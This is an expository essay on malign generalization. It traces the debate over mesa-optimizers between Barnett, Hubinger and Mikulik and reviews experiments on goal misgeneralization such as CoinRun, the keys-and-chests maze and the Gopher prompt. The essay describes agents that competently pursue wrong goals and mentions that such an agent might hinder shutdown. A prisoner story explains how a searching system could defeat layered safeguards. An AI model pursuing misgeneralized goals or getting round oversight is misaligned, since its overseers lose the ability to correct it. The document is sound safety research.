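# Malign generalization without internal search

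## The 2019 theory of learned optimizers and Barnett's first objection

In AI safety research, malign generalization occurs when a system that performed well in training does something harmful in circumstances its training did not contain. The harm is so serious that the developers would rather the system had stopped working altogether. Researchers disagree about what has to happen inside a system to produce this failure. An influential 2019 account concentrated on systems that search through possible plans for the ones that best serve a goal of their own. In two forum posts from December 2019 and January 2020, Matthew Barnett argued that the failure does not require such a search.

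Developers train a machine learning system instead of writing the rules for its behaviour. They choose a model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a criterion of success. A procedure such as gradient descent then adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the model scores better. In reinforcement learning, the model is called an agent, and the criterion is the reward it receives for its actions in an environment. Training favours parameters that lead to more reward. The score reflects only the situations that come up during training. If the system later meets different situations, a change called a distribution shift, a high training score guarantees little about how it will act.

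Some shift between training and deployment is inevitable. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, pointed out on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the date, at least, will always be new. He argued that continuing to train the system indefinitely does not help much, because it must still act on each new case before it can be corrected, and some actions cannot be undone.

### What counts as an optimizer

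In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what follows if training happens to produce a model that is itself an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through parameter settings, and planning algorithms also qualify.

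A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water in. Image classifiers are generally like the cap, in that training has optimized them for low error but they don't optimize anything themselves. Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, which can't be inferred just from the fact that its behaviour brings about some result.

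If training produces a model that searches, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and the model a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They use evolution to illustrate this, but only as an analogy. Natural selection favours organisms that spread their genes. Plants carry out heuristics that selection has tuned. Humans also plan, but for things like food or company rather than the frequency of their alleles, so a person may competently decide to have no children.

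Each of the two optimizers has its own objective. The base objective is the criterion, such as expected reward, by which the training procedure chooses between models. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which a mesa-optimizer chooses between its own possible outputs. Nobody writes the mesa-objective down; training simply happens upon one that works. Inner alignment is the problem of making it agree with the base objective, as opposed to outer alignment, the problem of finding a base objective that captures what the programmers intend. If one assumes that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective, the relation between the levels takes two lines:

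```
chosen θ  =  the θ that maximizes  E( O_base(π_θ) )
where π_θ =  the π that maximizes  E( O_mesa(π | θ) )
```

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, π for a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions), O for an objective and E for an expected value. The first line describes training. The second describes the trained model in operation, and it is the only line that contains the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy, and that score covers only situations that occur in training.

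Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioral objective, the one that a system appears to pursue. In principle, an observer could recover it by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behavior. Even bricks and bottle caps have behavioral objectives, because one can always write a function that awards 1 if the object does exactly what it does and 0 otherwise. Knowing that a brick maximizes such a function is useless. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a mesa-optimizer is more likely to have an informative behavioral objective, since something inside it systematically selects outputs that serve an end.

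Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Hubinger roughly why internal structure should matter when training selects on behaviour and behaviour does the harm. Hubinger answered that a model that searches and a model that runs on a bundle of heuristics may act identically on every training case and then generalize very differently. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, such as a tendency towards simple algorithms, and nobody can judge whether an optimizer is simple without first saying what an optimizer looks like inside. This is a fair reason to study search, but it doesn't show that the danger lies in search, and the 2019 paper's own example of misalignment hardly bears on that question.

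### The maze with red doors

In the example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A second objective gives 1 for reaching anything red. The two always give the same reward in the training mazes, so no amount of further training there could favour an agent that pursues doors over one that pursues red things.

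If the doors are instead blue and there are red objects that are not doors, a blue door earns 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, while a red object earns 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Hubinger and colleagues call the agent robustly aligned if it reliably goes to the blue doors and pseudo-aligned if it reliably goes to the red objects. They add in a footnote that it might also fail to generalize at all.

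A more informative training environment need not settle such questions. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An observer who attends to the delay can tell that the reward comes from the light and not from the pressing. But an agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so training that selects on output cannot favor either.

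These examples don't require the agent to search, but the definitions do. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "pseudo-aligned" for mesa-optimizers whose mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly elsewhere, and a system that runs no search has no mesa-objective. An agent could reach the red objects by something like habit, turning towards red whenever it came into view. It would take the same path through the maze as the pseudo-aligned agent, but it would not meet the definition of pseudo-aligned or, strictly speaking, be an inner alignment failure. The problem therefore remains without the second of the two lines above, because the first alone doesn't determine how the agent behaves in new mazes.

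Hubinger and colleagues knew of the gap. They explain in their eighth footnote that they ultimately worry about optimization towards a "coherent but unsafe objective", and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to make coherent objectives likely. They think this assumption is reasonable, but concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient, and ask for further work. Elsewhere they grant that many models of the time were probably just networks of highly tuned heuristics. So a critic who holds that search is unnecessary is taking up a question that they had left open, though the scope of their theory depends on the answer.

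### Breaking down and going astray

Suppose two agents enter the maze with blue doors. One bumps into the walls, and the other walks quickly to a red object. Both score zero on the base objective, and they fail equally by the usual measure of robustness, which is how far the score drops in new situations.

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note by another of the theory's co-authors, proposed measuring robustness on two axes instead of one, roughly capabilities and alignment. The blundering agent has lost its capabilities, while the other agent has kept them and only its objective has failed to carry over. Mikulik considered the second case more dangerous in general, since a sufficiently capable agent of this kind might even hinder attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always welcome, because people may well prefer a thoroughly confused system when the objective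 has gone wrong.

Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to ground the two axes in measurable quantities. Behavioral objectives make this harder because they are so easy to assign that one can always say the blundering agent's objective is to blunder, and that it fully succeeds. Still, most people could easily tell the two agents in the maze apart. Mikulik wrote about mesa-optimizers, but the two axes make sense for any system that can be good or bad at things.

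### Barnett's first objection

Barnett (2019) objected to the definition of an optimizer on two grounds in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, posted on 14 December 2019. One is that the definition excludes humans, who are supposed to be the prototype of a mesa-optimizer, because most of the optimizing people do is implicit. Barnett added in the discussion under the post that even when people make a decision, they usually consider three or four alternatives at most. Heuristics have therefore done most of the selecting before any comparison starts, and there is little reason to believe that the comparison uses an explicit objective function. If humans are not mesa-optimizers but are still dangerous, then a system can be dangerous without being a mesa-optimizer.

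The inference is sound, but the first premise is doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues attribute human behaviour to both heuristics and goal-directed optimization. Someone working out how to escape debt seems to do something much like a search over plans, and people presumably do their most elaborate harm when they plan this way. How far this defends the definition depends on what "explicit" means. Barnett read it strictly, to mean that one could easily extract the objective from the system, and predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would not be easy.

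Barnett's other ground is harder to answer because it rests on a constructed example. A small feedforward network, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers without looping back, is trained by reinforcement learning on a maze game with chests and keys. In this game, going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning the reward. (A proxy is a feature that goes together with the intended goal in training but may not do so later.) The network doesn't need to plan, because it can follow a wall until a key comes into sight and then move towards the key. The agent has only this rule of thumb, though an observer would naturally suppose that it prefers more keys to fewer and plans accordingly. Barnett remarked that the only selection happens at the last step, which picks the largest of the network's output values. If collecting keys no longer earned the reward, such an agent could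 go on collecting them as competently as before. Barnett described what a network of this kind could do and did not report on the insides of a trained one, so the example shows that a heuristic would suffice, which is enough for a claim about what is possible, but leaves open whether training would find it.

Barnett's remedy was to keep the concern about malign generalization but drop the theory of learned optimizers. By Barnett's definition, malign generalization happens when people train a system on an objective X and in deployment it brings about Y, where Y is so bad that they would prefer the system to fail completely. Mesa-optimizers might still be especially prone to this, but someone would have to show that they are.

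Barnett credited the term "malign generalization" to Hjalmar Wijk. In *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* (2019), Wijk tried to describe the alignment problem without using words like agency, goals or optimization. Wijk wrote that in a benign failure of generalization, the system does something random or stupid, to little effect. In a malign failure, it generalizes competently but not in the way its makers want, and the effects may be catastrophic. In one of Wijk's examples, developers use a simulation to select a robot for clearing garbage dumps. In a real dump, the robot clears the garbage by building self-replicating nanobots, which go on to consume the earth. It knows how to build those particular nanobots and nothing else. The story is contrived, as Wijk acknowledges, but it describes a catastrophe without a generally intelligent machine.

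Wijk in turn took the distinction between benign and malign failures from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and its meaning seems to have loosened a little since. Mikulik, who cites Christiano for the same terms, equates a malign failure with the competent pursuit of a wrong objective. Wijk's version mentions competence but not the objective. Barnett's mentions neither, and taken literally, it would cover a machine that does more damage when half broken than when fully broken. Barnett evidently did not intend that, since the post presents the new term as a way to discuss capabilities that stay robust when alignment does not.

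Wijk did not draw Barnett's conclusion either. Wijk conjectured that if training favors simple models strongly enough and tests them in a sufficiently general set of situations, a large share of the models that pass will be effective maximizers of some utility function. Avoiding malign generalization would then largely mean avoiding misaligned mesa-optimizers. Wijk thought the usual focus on optimizers was probably right, but was uneasy about resting humanity's safety on that assumption.

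The key-collecting rule of thumb makes a good case that competent but misdirected behaviour can occur without internal search. But an agent that hoards keys in a toy maze is no evidence for the stronger claim that systems whose misalignment does not lie in a search can be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The agent is arguably not even malign in Barnett's sense, because it is hard to see why anyone would prefer it to fail completely.

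Hubinger, responding to Barnett's first post, suspected but was not sure that all the most worrying models search internally in some sense. Wei Dai, another forum contributor, asked for a realistic scenario of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer. Barnett conceded that the post had few examples. Four weeks later, in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), he tried to provide one, a lunar lander that steers toward red ground.

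## The red-seeking lunar lander and the replies to it

Barnett's second post, of 12 January 2020, begins with a general pattern for an agent that never compares plans. Programmers know the pattern as a switch statement. The program works out which case on a list it is facing and runs the instructions that belong to that case. A switch-case agent does this over and over:

```
repeat:
    s = class of the present situation, judging by the observation
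    if s = 1:  run action sequence 1
    if s = 2:  run action sequence 2
    ...
```

The loop doesn't generate or score alternatives. Barnett thought that assigning the agent a utility function, as one can to a brick, would generally confuse more than it clarified. The loop can go wrong by misclassifying a situation. If the agent mistakes a class 2 situation for class 1, it runs the class 1 actions as smoothly as ever, though they don't suit the situation.

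### The lander

Barnett's example adapts the lunar lander task from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated environments for reinforcement learning. The agent fires thrusters to bring a small craft down on a landing pad, defined as the ground between two flags, and earns a reward for landing there. Barnett's one change is that the pad is always red during training and the agent can see the color. The agent might learn to look for the flags, but it might just as well learn to look for red ground.

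Barnett then gives three rules for the loop. If the red ground is to the left, the agent runs its left thruster at 45% and its right thruster at 50%. If it is to the right, the agent swaps the two settings. If it is directly below, the agent runs both at 35%, which presumably lets the craft sink. After training, the lander is deployed where the pad is blue and a crater is red.

| What the agent does | Training: red pad between two flags | Deployment: blue pad between two flags, red crater elsewhere |
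|---|---|---|
| Go to red | Lands on the pad | Lands in the crater |
| Go between the flags | Lands on the pad | Lands on the pad |

As with the red doors in the 2019 maze, more training of the same kind would not separate these two policies. It also would not rule out a stricter policy that lands only on ground that is both red and between flags. That lander would find no target at deployment, so it would also fail, but it would not steer skilfully to the wrong place.

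Barnett sketched this lander but did not train one, and the three rules could hardly fly one, because they ignore speed and tilt. A craft drifting quickly to the left would keep pushing left until it had passed the red ground, and a craft in free fall would get the same 35% as one that was hovering. The omission probably doesn't matter to the argument, since a rule that included speed and tilt could still be a fixed formula that turns readings into thruster settings. But we can't tell from the sketch whether training would produce such a formula, or whether the formula would depend on colour. Mikulik made a related point about an environment with keys and boxes. If a trained agent did collect keys, people might still dispute whether such a simple policy counted as a mesa-optimizer, but they would at least have "a concrete agent to disagree about".

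Barnett called the outcome catastrophic, then conceded in an added note that the word might be too strong for a craft that lands safely in a crater. He suggested instead imagining a lunar vehicle that veers into the crater when it could have sat still and waited for instructions. This fits his definition of malign generalization better than the key-collecting agent did, since the vehicle's owners would prefer it to do nothing, although they lose only the vehicle.

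### Mistaken beliefs and different goals

Barnett at first describes the lander as "mistaken" about the state of the world, like a person who acts confidently on a falsehood. If so, the problem ought to shrink as agents improve, because more capable agents presumably have more accurate beliefs. Barnett rejects this reply because the lander locates the red ground perfectly well, and a better camera would only take it to the crater more reliably. People didn't want it to go there, and one could equally describe it as having goals contrary to theirs.

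The three rules support this, because they contain no entry for "landing pad" that new evidence could correct. The agent could acquire any amount of information about flags and still steer by colour. Rewarding it for landing on blue pads might well change the rules, but that would be further training, and the developers would first have to notice the problem.

A commenter went further, suggesting that if one can switch so easily between calling the lander mistaken and saying it has different goals, both descriptions may be anthropomorphic, crediting the agent with dispositions it doesn't have. The commenter had no better vocabulary to offer. The criticism seems right about the lander, but it doesn't weaken Barnett's argument there, because anyone who has read the lander's rules can predict the trip to the crater without mentioning beliefs or goals. Nobody can simply read the rules of a large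 trained network, so "it heads for red ground" may be the most useful description anyone has of one.

### Subroutines that search

Barnett anticipated the objection that only an agent that searches could be competent enough to cause a real catastrophe. He answers with an agent that keeps the same outer loop but can call on a vast array of subroutines, some of which prove theorems or compute the fastest route to Paris. The loop still takes in an observation, classifies the situation and runs whatever subroutines belong to that class. Since the subroutines can be arbitrarily complex, Barnett sees no fundamental barrier to high competence. Some of them can even run powerful searches, so agents that search explicitly would have no competitive advantage over this one. However, the outer loop can still misclassify the situation.

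Suppose a city puts such an agent in charge of its demolition machines, and that in training every condemned building had a red notice on the door. The agent has learned to demolish any building with a red notice, and it uses a subroutine that searches through thousands of plans for a quick way to do so without damaging the neighbouring buildings. If a hospital then puts up a red notice about visiting hours, the agent runs the search and demolishes the hospital. The fault lies in the rule that started the search, since the search itself worked perfectly.

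This step supports the claim that a capable agent's misalignment need not lie in its search, but not the claim that a capable agent can do without search, because this agent relies on search for the difficult parts of its work. The phrase "without internal search" in the post's title makes the two claims easy to confuse.

One commenter objected that computing the fastest route to Paris surely involves search. They thought the example would work only if no subroutine searched over actions and the subroutines, called in the agent's usual order, didn't amount to a search either. They accepted that such an agent was possible in principle, since a big enough look-up table would do, but thought it would probably lose to agents that search at least as much as humans do. They asked why humans evolved to search if bundles of heuristics worked equally well in the environments where humans evolved.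 Barnett replied that his example does use search, but that the search is not the misaligned part. The commenter then withdrew the objection, explaining that they had thought the post was about agents with no search at all.

Even after the withdrawal, the remark about evolution is a reasonable argument against agents with no search, and Barnett did not address it by enlarging his agent. The commenter also described an agent that cries and flails when in pain, grins at an attractive mate and otherwise searches for the action it expects to produce the most grandchildren. They saw no meaningful difference between this agent and one without the first two rules. That is reasonable if the rules can at worst make the agent cry or grin, but it would be wrong if one of them could start the demolition planner.

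Another commenter brought up ants, which sometimes fall into a "death spiral". An ant colony carries out a kind of search through the combined behaviour of many ants, whether or not any single ant searches, and in unusual cases the same pattern of behaviour produces the spiral. So even when no part of a system searches, it can be hard to say whether the system as a whole does.

### Piecewise objectives

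Hubinger's reply implies a dilemma for Barnett. If the subroutines search, the agent is "just optimization where the objective is determined by a switch statement", and it fits the 2019 framework pretty neatly. If nothing in the agent searches, as in the lander, it probably lacks capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Hubinger accepted that one could build simple examples in which something like capability carries over and the objective does not. He leaned toward the view that serious risk requires optimization, but was "pretty uncertain" about it.

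Barnett objected to the talk of objectives. An objective normally scores how well an agent has achieved something, and he did not see how a switch statement could determine one. Suppose someone is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could say that this person maximizes the probability of becoming a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but Barnett found that unnatural and would sooner call the person a switch-case agent. Hubinger replied that piecewise objectives seemed natural to him and that he saw no reason to expect objectives to be continuous. Barnett then compared such descriptions to saying that a calculator maximizes the probability of whatever outputs its source code produces, which adds nothing to what one could learn from the code.

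The coin example arguably helps Hubinger. Once the coin has landed heads, the person must get into medical school, pay for it and pass the exams. Someone who knows that the person is trying to become a doctor can predict a good deal about how they will handle obstacles the instruction never mentioned. Knowing the calculator's supposed objective allows no such predictions, and knowing the lander's allows few. If one of its thrusters broke, the lander would apply the same settings as before and miss the red ground. So Hubinger seems right about switch-case agents whose subroutines search, and Barnett about those that have only fixed responses. Both offered mainly intuitions about which kind a dangerous AI system would resemble, and later researchers have offered some evidence.

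Part of the disagreement is about words. Hubinger could count the rule about red notices as part of the demolition agent's objective, which would make the hospital's destruction an ordinary case of a misaligned mesa-optimizer causing harm, while Barnett could count the rule as something outside the search. Both would predict that the agent destroys the hospital, but the difference starts to matter when somebody has to find the fault in advance.

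### What to look for inside a network

Interpretability researchers study a network's internals to work out what it is computing. In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Hubinger said it would be quite helpful if all the worrying models did search, because researchers might then be able to split a model into pieces, either through its architecture or with transparency tools, and presumably examine the objective separately. Barnett was concerned that a tool built on this assumption would fail on an agent like the lander, which has no such objective to extract. He expected the problem to be worse if the conditions were complicated, nested and repeated within a larger loop.

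Hubinger was less concerned about switch-case agents, because once researchers understand the fixed heuristics in the switch, they have a pretty good grasp of the agent's objective, and most of the remaining work lies in understanding the optimization. He was more concerned about an agent whose objective changes in a feedback loop with its own optimization. The conditions in the switch would then depend on the agent's searches, and the searches on the conditions, possibly many layers deep. He thought AI systems might work this way, since humans seem to do something like it. He maintained that even this agent would get its robust capabilities from search. After Barnett's comparison with the calculator, Hubinger wrote that he didn't feel Barnett was really understanding the point, and the two agreed to talk by video instead.

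Hubinger is plainly right about three readable rules, since anyone who reads them will notice the word "red". But a trained network doesn't come with readable rules, and the practical danger is that developers will use a tool to search for an objective, find none and wrongly conclude that the network is safe. To detect the lander's problem, they would need to find out which features of its input determine what it does, whether or not it has an objective.

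Assumptions about a system's internal structure can still be useful. Mikulik argued elsewhere on the forum that if we know only that a system looks as if it optimizes for something, we cannot tell when that description will stop being accurate. If we also know that the system makes its decisions by evaluating that thing internally, we can at least expect trouble where the evaluation fails to connect with the rest of the system. Mikulik was therefore wary of discarding such assumptions before anyone had shown them to be unhelpful.

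But future systems may not have such a convenient structure. Mikulik thought that if progress came mainly from larger models and more computing power, AI systems would probably represent objectives much as humans do. If people instead designed an architecture in which each part had its own role, more explicit objectives would be likely than under scaling alone. Mikulik tentatively expected the designed systems to be safer and easier to interpret, but the scaled-up systems to perform better with enough computing power.

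### Three prisoners

Barnett had played down how much of human behaviour is explicit optimization. A commenter under the first post responded with a story about three prisoners. Alice does everything, even eating and sleeping, in order to escape. Carol would walk through an open door if she found one, but she spends her days reading, working and socializing. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for the remaining hour. He spends about half of that hour watching the guards and exploring the grounds at scattered moments, and the other half sitting in his cell before bed, thinking hard about how to get out.

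Psychologically, Bob is like Carol. To the prison's architect, he is like Alice. The commenter imagined five layers of security, each of them 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together, and if the failures are independent, the probability of that is

```
0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1  =  0.00001
```

so the prison holds her with 99.999% certainty. Bob will engineer a situation in which all five layers fail at once. Alice would get there sooner, but not enormously sooner. The commenter concluded that what matters is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour. It need not explain all of it.

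This is the best reason in either discussion to think that search makes a system more dangerous. A system that searches can find the rare combination of circumstances in which every safeguard fails, whereas a system made up of habits would reach it only by chance. The figure for Carol assumes that the five doors open independently, though. A power cut that opened them all would let her walk out, and a distribution shift might similarly disable several safeguards at once without anyone having planned it. The story also doesn't bear on the demolition agent, because the demolition planner's search, unlike Bob's, is not misaligned.

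Another commenter replied that the argument for risk had never depended on the definition of a mesa-optimizer. It requires only that a system's capabilities carry over to new situations while its objective, judged by its behavior, does not. They added that Bob is also a problem for interpretability, because researchers who followed the 2019 definition might develop techniques for finding a mesa-objective in a network's weights, and these probably would not work on a system like Bob.

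### Goals without optimizers

Mikulik, though a co-author of the 2019 paper, was willing to give up a good part of its theory. Replying to Barnett's first post, Mikulik separated two claims. The first, "Optimisers", is that the agents in question are well described as optimizers, and Mikulik was happy to drop it. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that the agents' own goals will in general be distinct from the reward, however the agents are best described. Mikulik regarded this as the theory's primary claim and wanted to keep it. Barnett's point about humans does not count against that claim. Mikulik also granted that the paper could have benefited from a broader view, though this was hard to see at the time.

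Mikulik resisted a retreat to malign generalization alone, a notion that makes no reference to goals. He suspected that solutions would come from an opinionated view of how agents are structured, along with an account of why that view applies to real agents and how people can use the structure to align them. Barnett replied that people who don't yet understand a phenomenon do better to describe it without a theory, because a wrong model leads them to wrong conclusions about why things happen.

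Another participant in the same discussion proposed a middle position. One can worry that a system will generalize badly in some arbitrary way, which assumes very little, or that it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function, which assumes a lot. The middle position is to worry that the system can sensibly be called goal-directed and has a goal that differs from the base objective, without assuming anything about its internal workings. The participant wanted people to worry about this case and thought the 2019 paper had led most readers to worry about explicit search instead. Mikulik basically agreed. The lander just about fits the middle case if reliably heading for red ground counts as having a goal.

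Rohin Shah sided with Barnett when reviewing the lander post in the Alignment Newsletter, an email digest of research. Shah had already called it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense, but noted that Barnett wrote the first post right after the two of them talked, so this agreement was not independent evidence. On the second post, Shah generally agreed that powerful agents could follow heuristics rather than search, though Shah's summary allows that the heuristics may themselves involve search. Shah also reported that "others with differing intuitions did not find this post convincing".

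## Experiments on agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Shah also proposed the name researchers now use for this kind of failure, goal misgeneralization. By then the discussion had begun to move away from what counts as an optimizer. In 2020 Hubinger used the term "objective robustness failure" for a system whose capabilities carry over to new situations but whose objective does not. A year later, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco contrasted two framings of the problem. In the objective-focused framing, researchers start with the system's objective and ask whether it matches the intended one, so they need some view of what it means for a system to have an objective. In the generalization-focused framing, they ask whether training rewards the right behaviour and whether that behaviour carries over to new situations, so they can run experiments without first settling whether a switch statement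 determines an objective.

### Two definitions that leave out search

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but "appears to optimize a different reward". They note that this can happen without mesa-optimization. Mesa-optimization can also occur without goal misgeneralization, since a mesa-optimizer might have the right objective and pursue it by undesirable means.

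Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. The model need not represent a goal internally, and they state that explicit search is unnecessary. They chose only examples in which the system does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task, which excludes trivial cases such as a brick being good at being a brick.

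Neither definition specifies how bad the outcome must be. Barnett called generalization malign only if people would prefer that the system fail completely, whereas a game-playing agent can misgeneralize its goal without anyone minding much. The experiments are therefore mostly relevant to the claim that competent misdirected behaviour can occur without search, and much less to whether it could be catastrophic.

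### Coins, cheese and yellow gems

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

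Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more reliably in the tests, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their original agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it had apparently been collecting coins by bumping into them. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

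Location was a more persistent proxy in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. The corner no longer predicted the reward exactly, but the agents kept using location until the region was quite large.

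Another of their maze experiments is the most similar to Barnett's lander, because the agent has to choose between colour and shape. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and was then tested in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The training reward was the same whether the designers wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things, and the result is goal misgeneralization only if they wanted lines.

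Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that "go to yellow" does not quite describe what the agent had learned. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. An agent receives its image as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that has learned to look for its goal in the green grid will therefore detect a yellow gem but not a red line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, as if they were now pursuing shape. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed also differed in what they preferred.

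The choice of grid was only a partial explanation, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Still, the result suggests that people could misread the goal of Barnett's lander too. Someone who saw the trained lander fly to red ground might call it a red-seeker, then be surprised when it also flew to white ground, which is just as bright in the red grid.

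More recent agents have generalized the other way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one goal and then another, and tested each with 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and an agent's first goal still influenced its choices after training on the second. To test whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Under this model, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, should pick A over C about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the rest.

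Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search makes coherent objectives likely. The agents' preferences are coherent in a modest sense, but a network that simply reacts more strongly to crosses than to rings would show the same preferences, so their coherence is weak evidence of search.

### Barnett's keys and a wall that gives way

Langosco and colleagues also ran a real experiment with the game of keys and chests that Barnett proposed in 2019. They rewarded an agent for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

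The agent nevertheless went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it was distracted by the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those. Barnett had described a network that moves towards any key it sees, but hadn't shown that training would produce one. This agent behaves like that network. It is hard to imagine a competent planner trying to pick up the inventory display, though a planner with a poor picture of its world might, and the experiment didn't examine the network's computations.

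In another CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's two connected networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent pursuing the states the critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the actor went through and kept going right every time it reached the wall (n = 114).

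The critic is the closest thing in this system to an explicit objective, but the agent did not act on it. Anyone who inspected the critic to learn the agent's goal would have got the wrong answer. This shows that the actor isn't searching for what the critic rates highly, though it may still run a search of its own.

### Telling agents from devices

Mikulik had found no obvious way to measure capabilities separately from alignment. Langosco and colleagues proposed a partial solution, adapting earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. Their test compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system did. The trajectory came either from an agent, which acts to earn some unknown reward R, or from a device, which follows some fixed rule d.

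```
p_agent(τ)  =  sum over rewards R of  p(τ | R) × prior(R)
p_device(τ) =  sum over rules d of    p(τ | d) × prior(d)
```

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agent is greater than p_device. This definition was tried on four kinds of trajectory in a 20-by-20 grid. The trajectories were scripted to imitate different kinds of success and failure, and did not come from trained agents.

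| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. When the system goes to the goal's old place, the difference is 15.9, so the agent explanation makes the trajectory about e^15.9, or eight million, times more probable than the device explanation does. The device explanation fits the wandering system better. The test therefore separates a system that goes competently to the wrong place from one that has broken down, at least on a small grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly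 becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to choose.

But the test can't distinguish search from a good set of rules. The devices in this experiment are very simple, because they respond only to the kind of square directly in front of them. The rule "go right until you are level with the corner, then go up" takes a shortest path to the corner on an open grid, as a planner would. This rule depends on position, so it isn't among the devices, and the test would classify it as an agent. The test might well classify Barnett's lander as an agent for the same reason.

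### Failures with and without an explicit objective

Most of these experimenters set out to produce the failure, so their results are weak evidence of how often it would happen otherwise. Shah and colleagues make this point about many of their own examples, but one example arose by accident. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, often alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When its partner was an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that too and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

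The agent could observe its own reward, so its mistake, like the lander's, did not come from a lack of information.

In another case, with more lasting damage, an agent is rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. While the agent is unskilled, getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Once it becomes good enough, it usually clears the forest and then gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to limit its chopping. In a version where trees can't grow back once all are gone, the agent cuts them all down and never recovers. The agent reaches these unfamiliar situations through its own growing competence, without any outside change.

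The failure can also arise from a prompt alone. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It behaved as though it had to ask at least one question, which could be called a goal, though "habit" seems to describe it equally well.

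To find the same failure in a system that certainly does maximize something, Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that books flights for a user named Alice. It scores each flight by multiplying the cost, the number of stops and a night indicator (1 for a night flight, 0 otherwise) by three weights, then books the flight with the highest score. It learns the weights by looking for values that reproduce Alice's past choices. Her true weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The assistant learns [1, −5, 2] instead. In her two past trips, she chose as follows:

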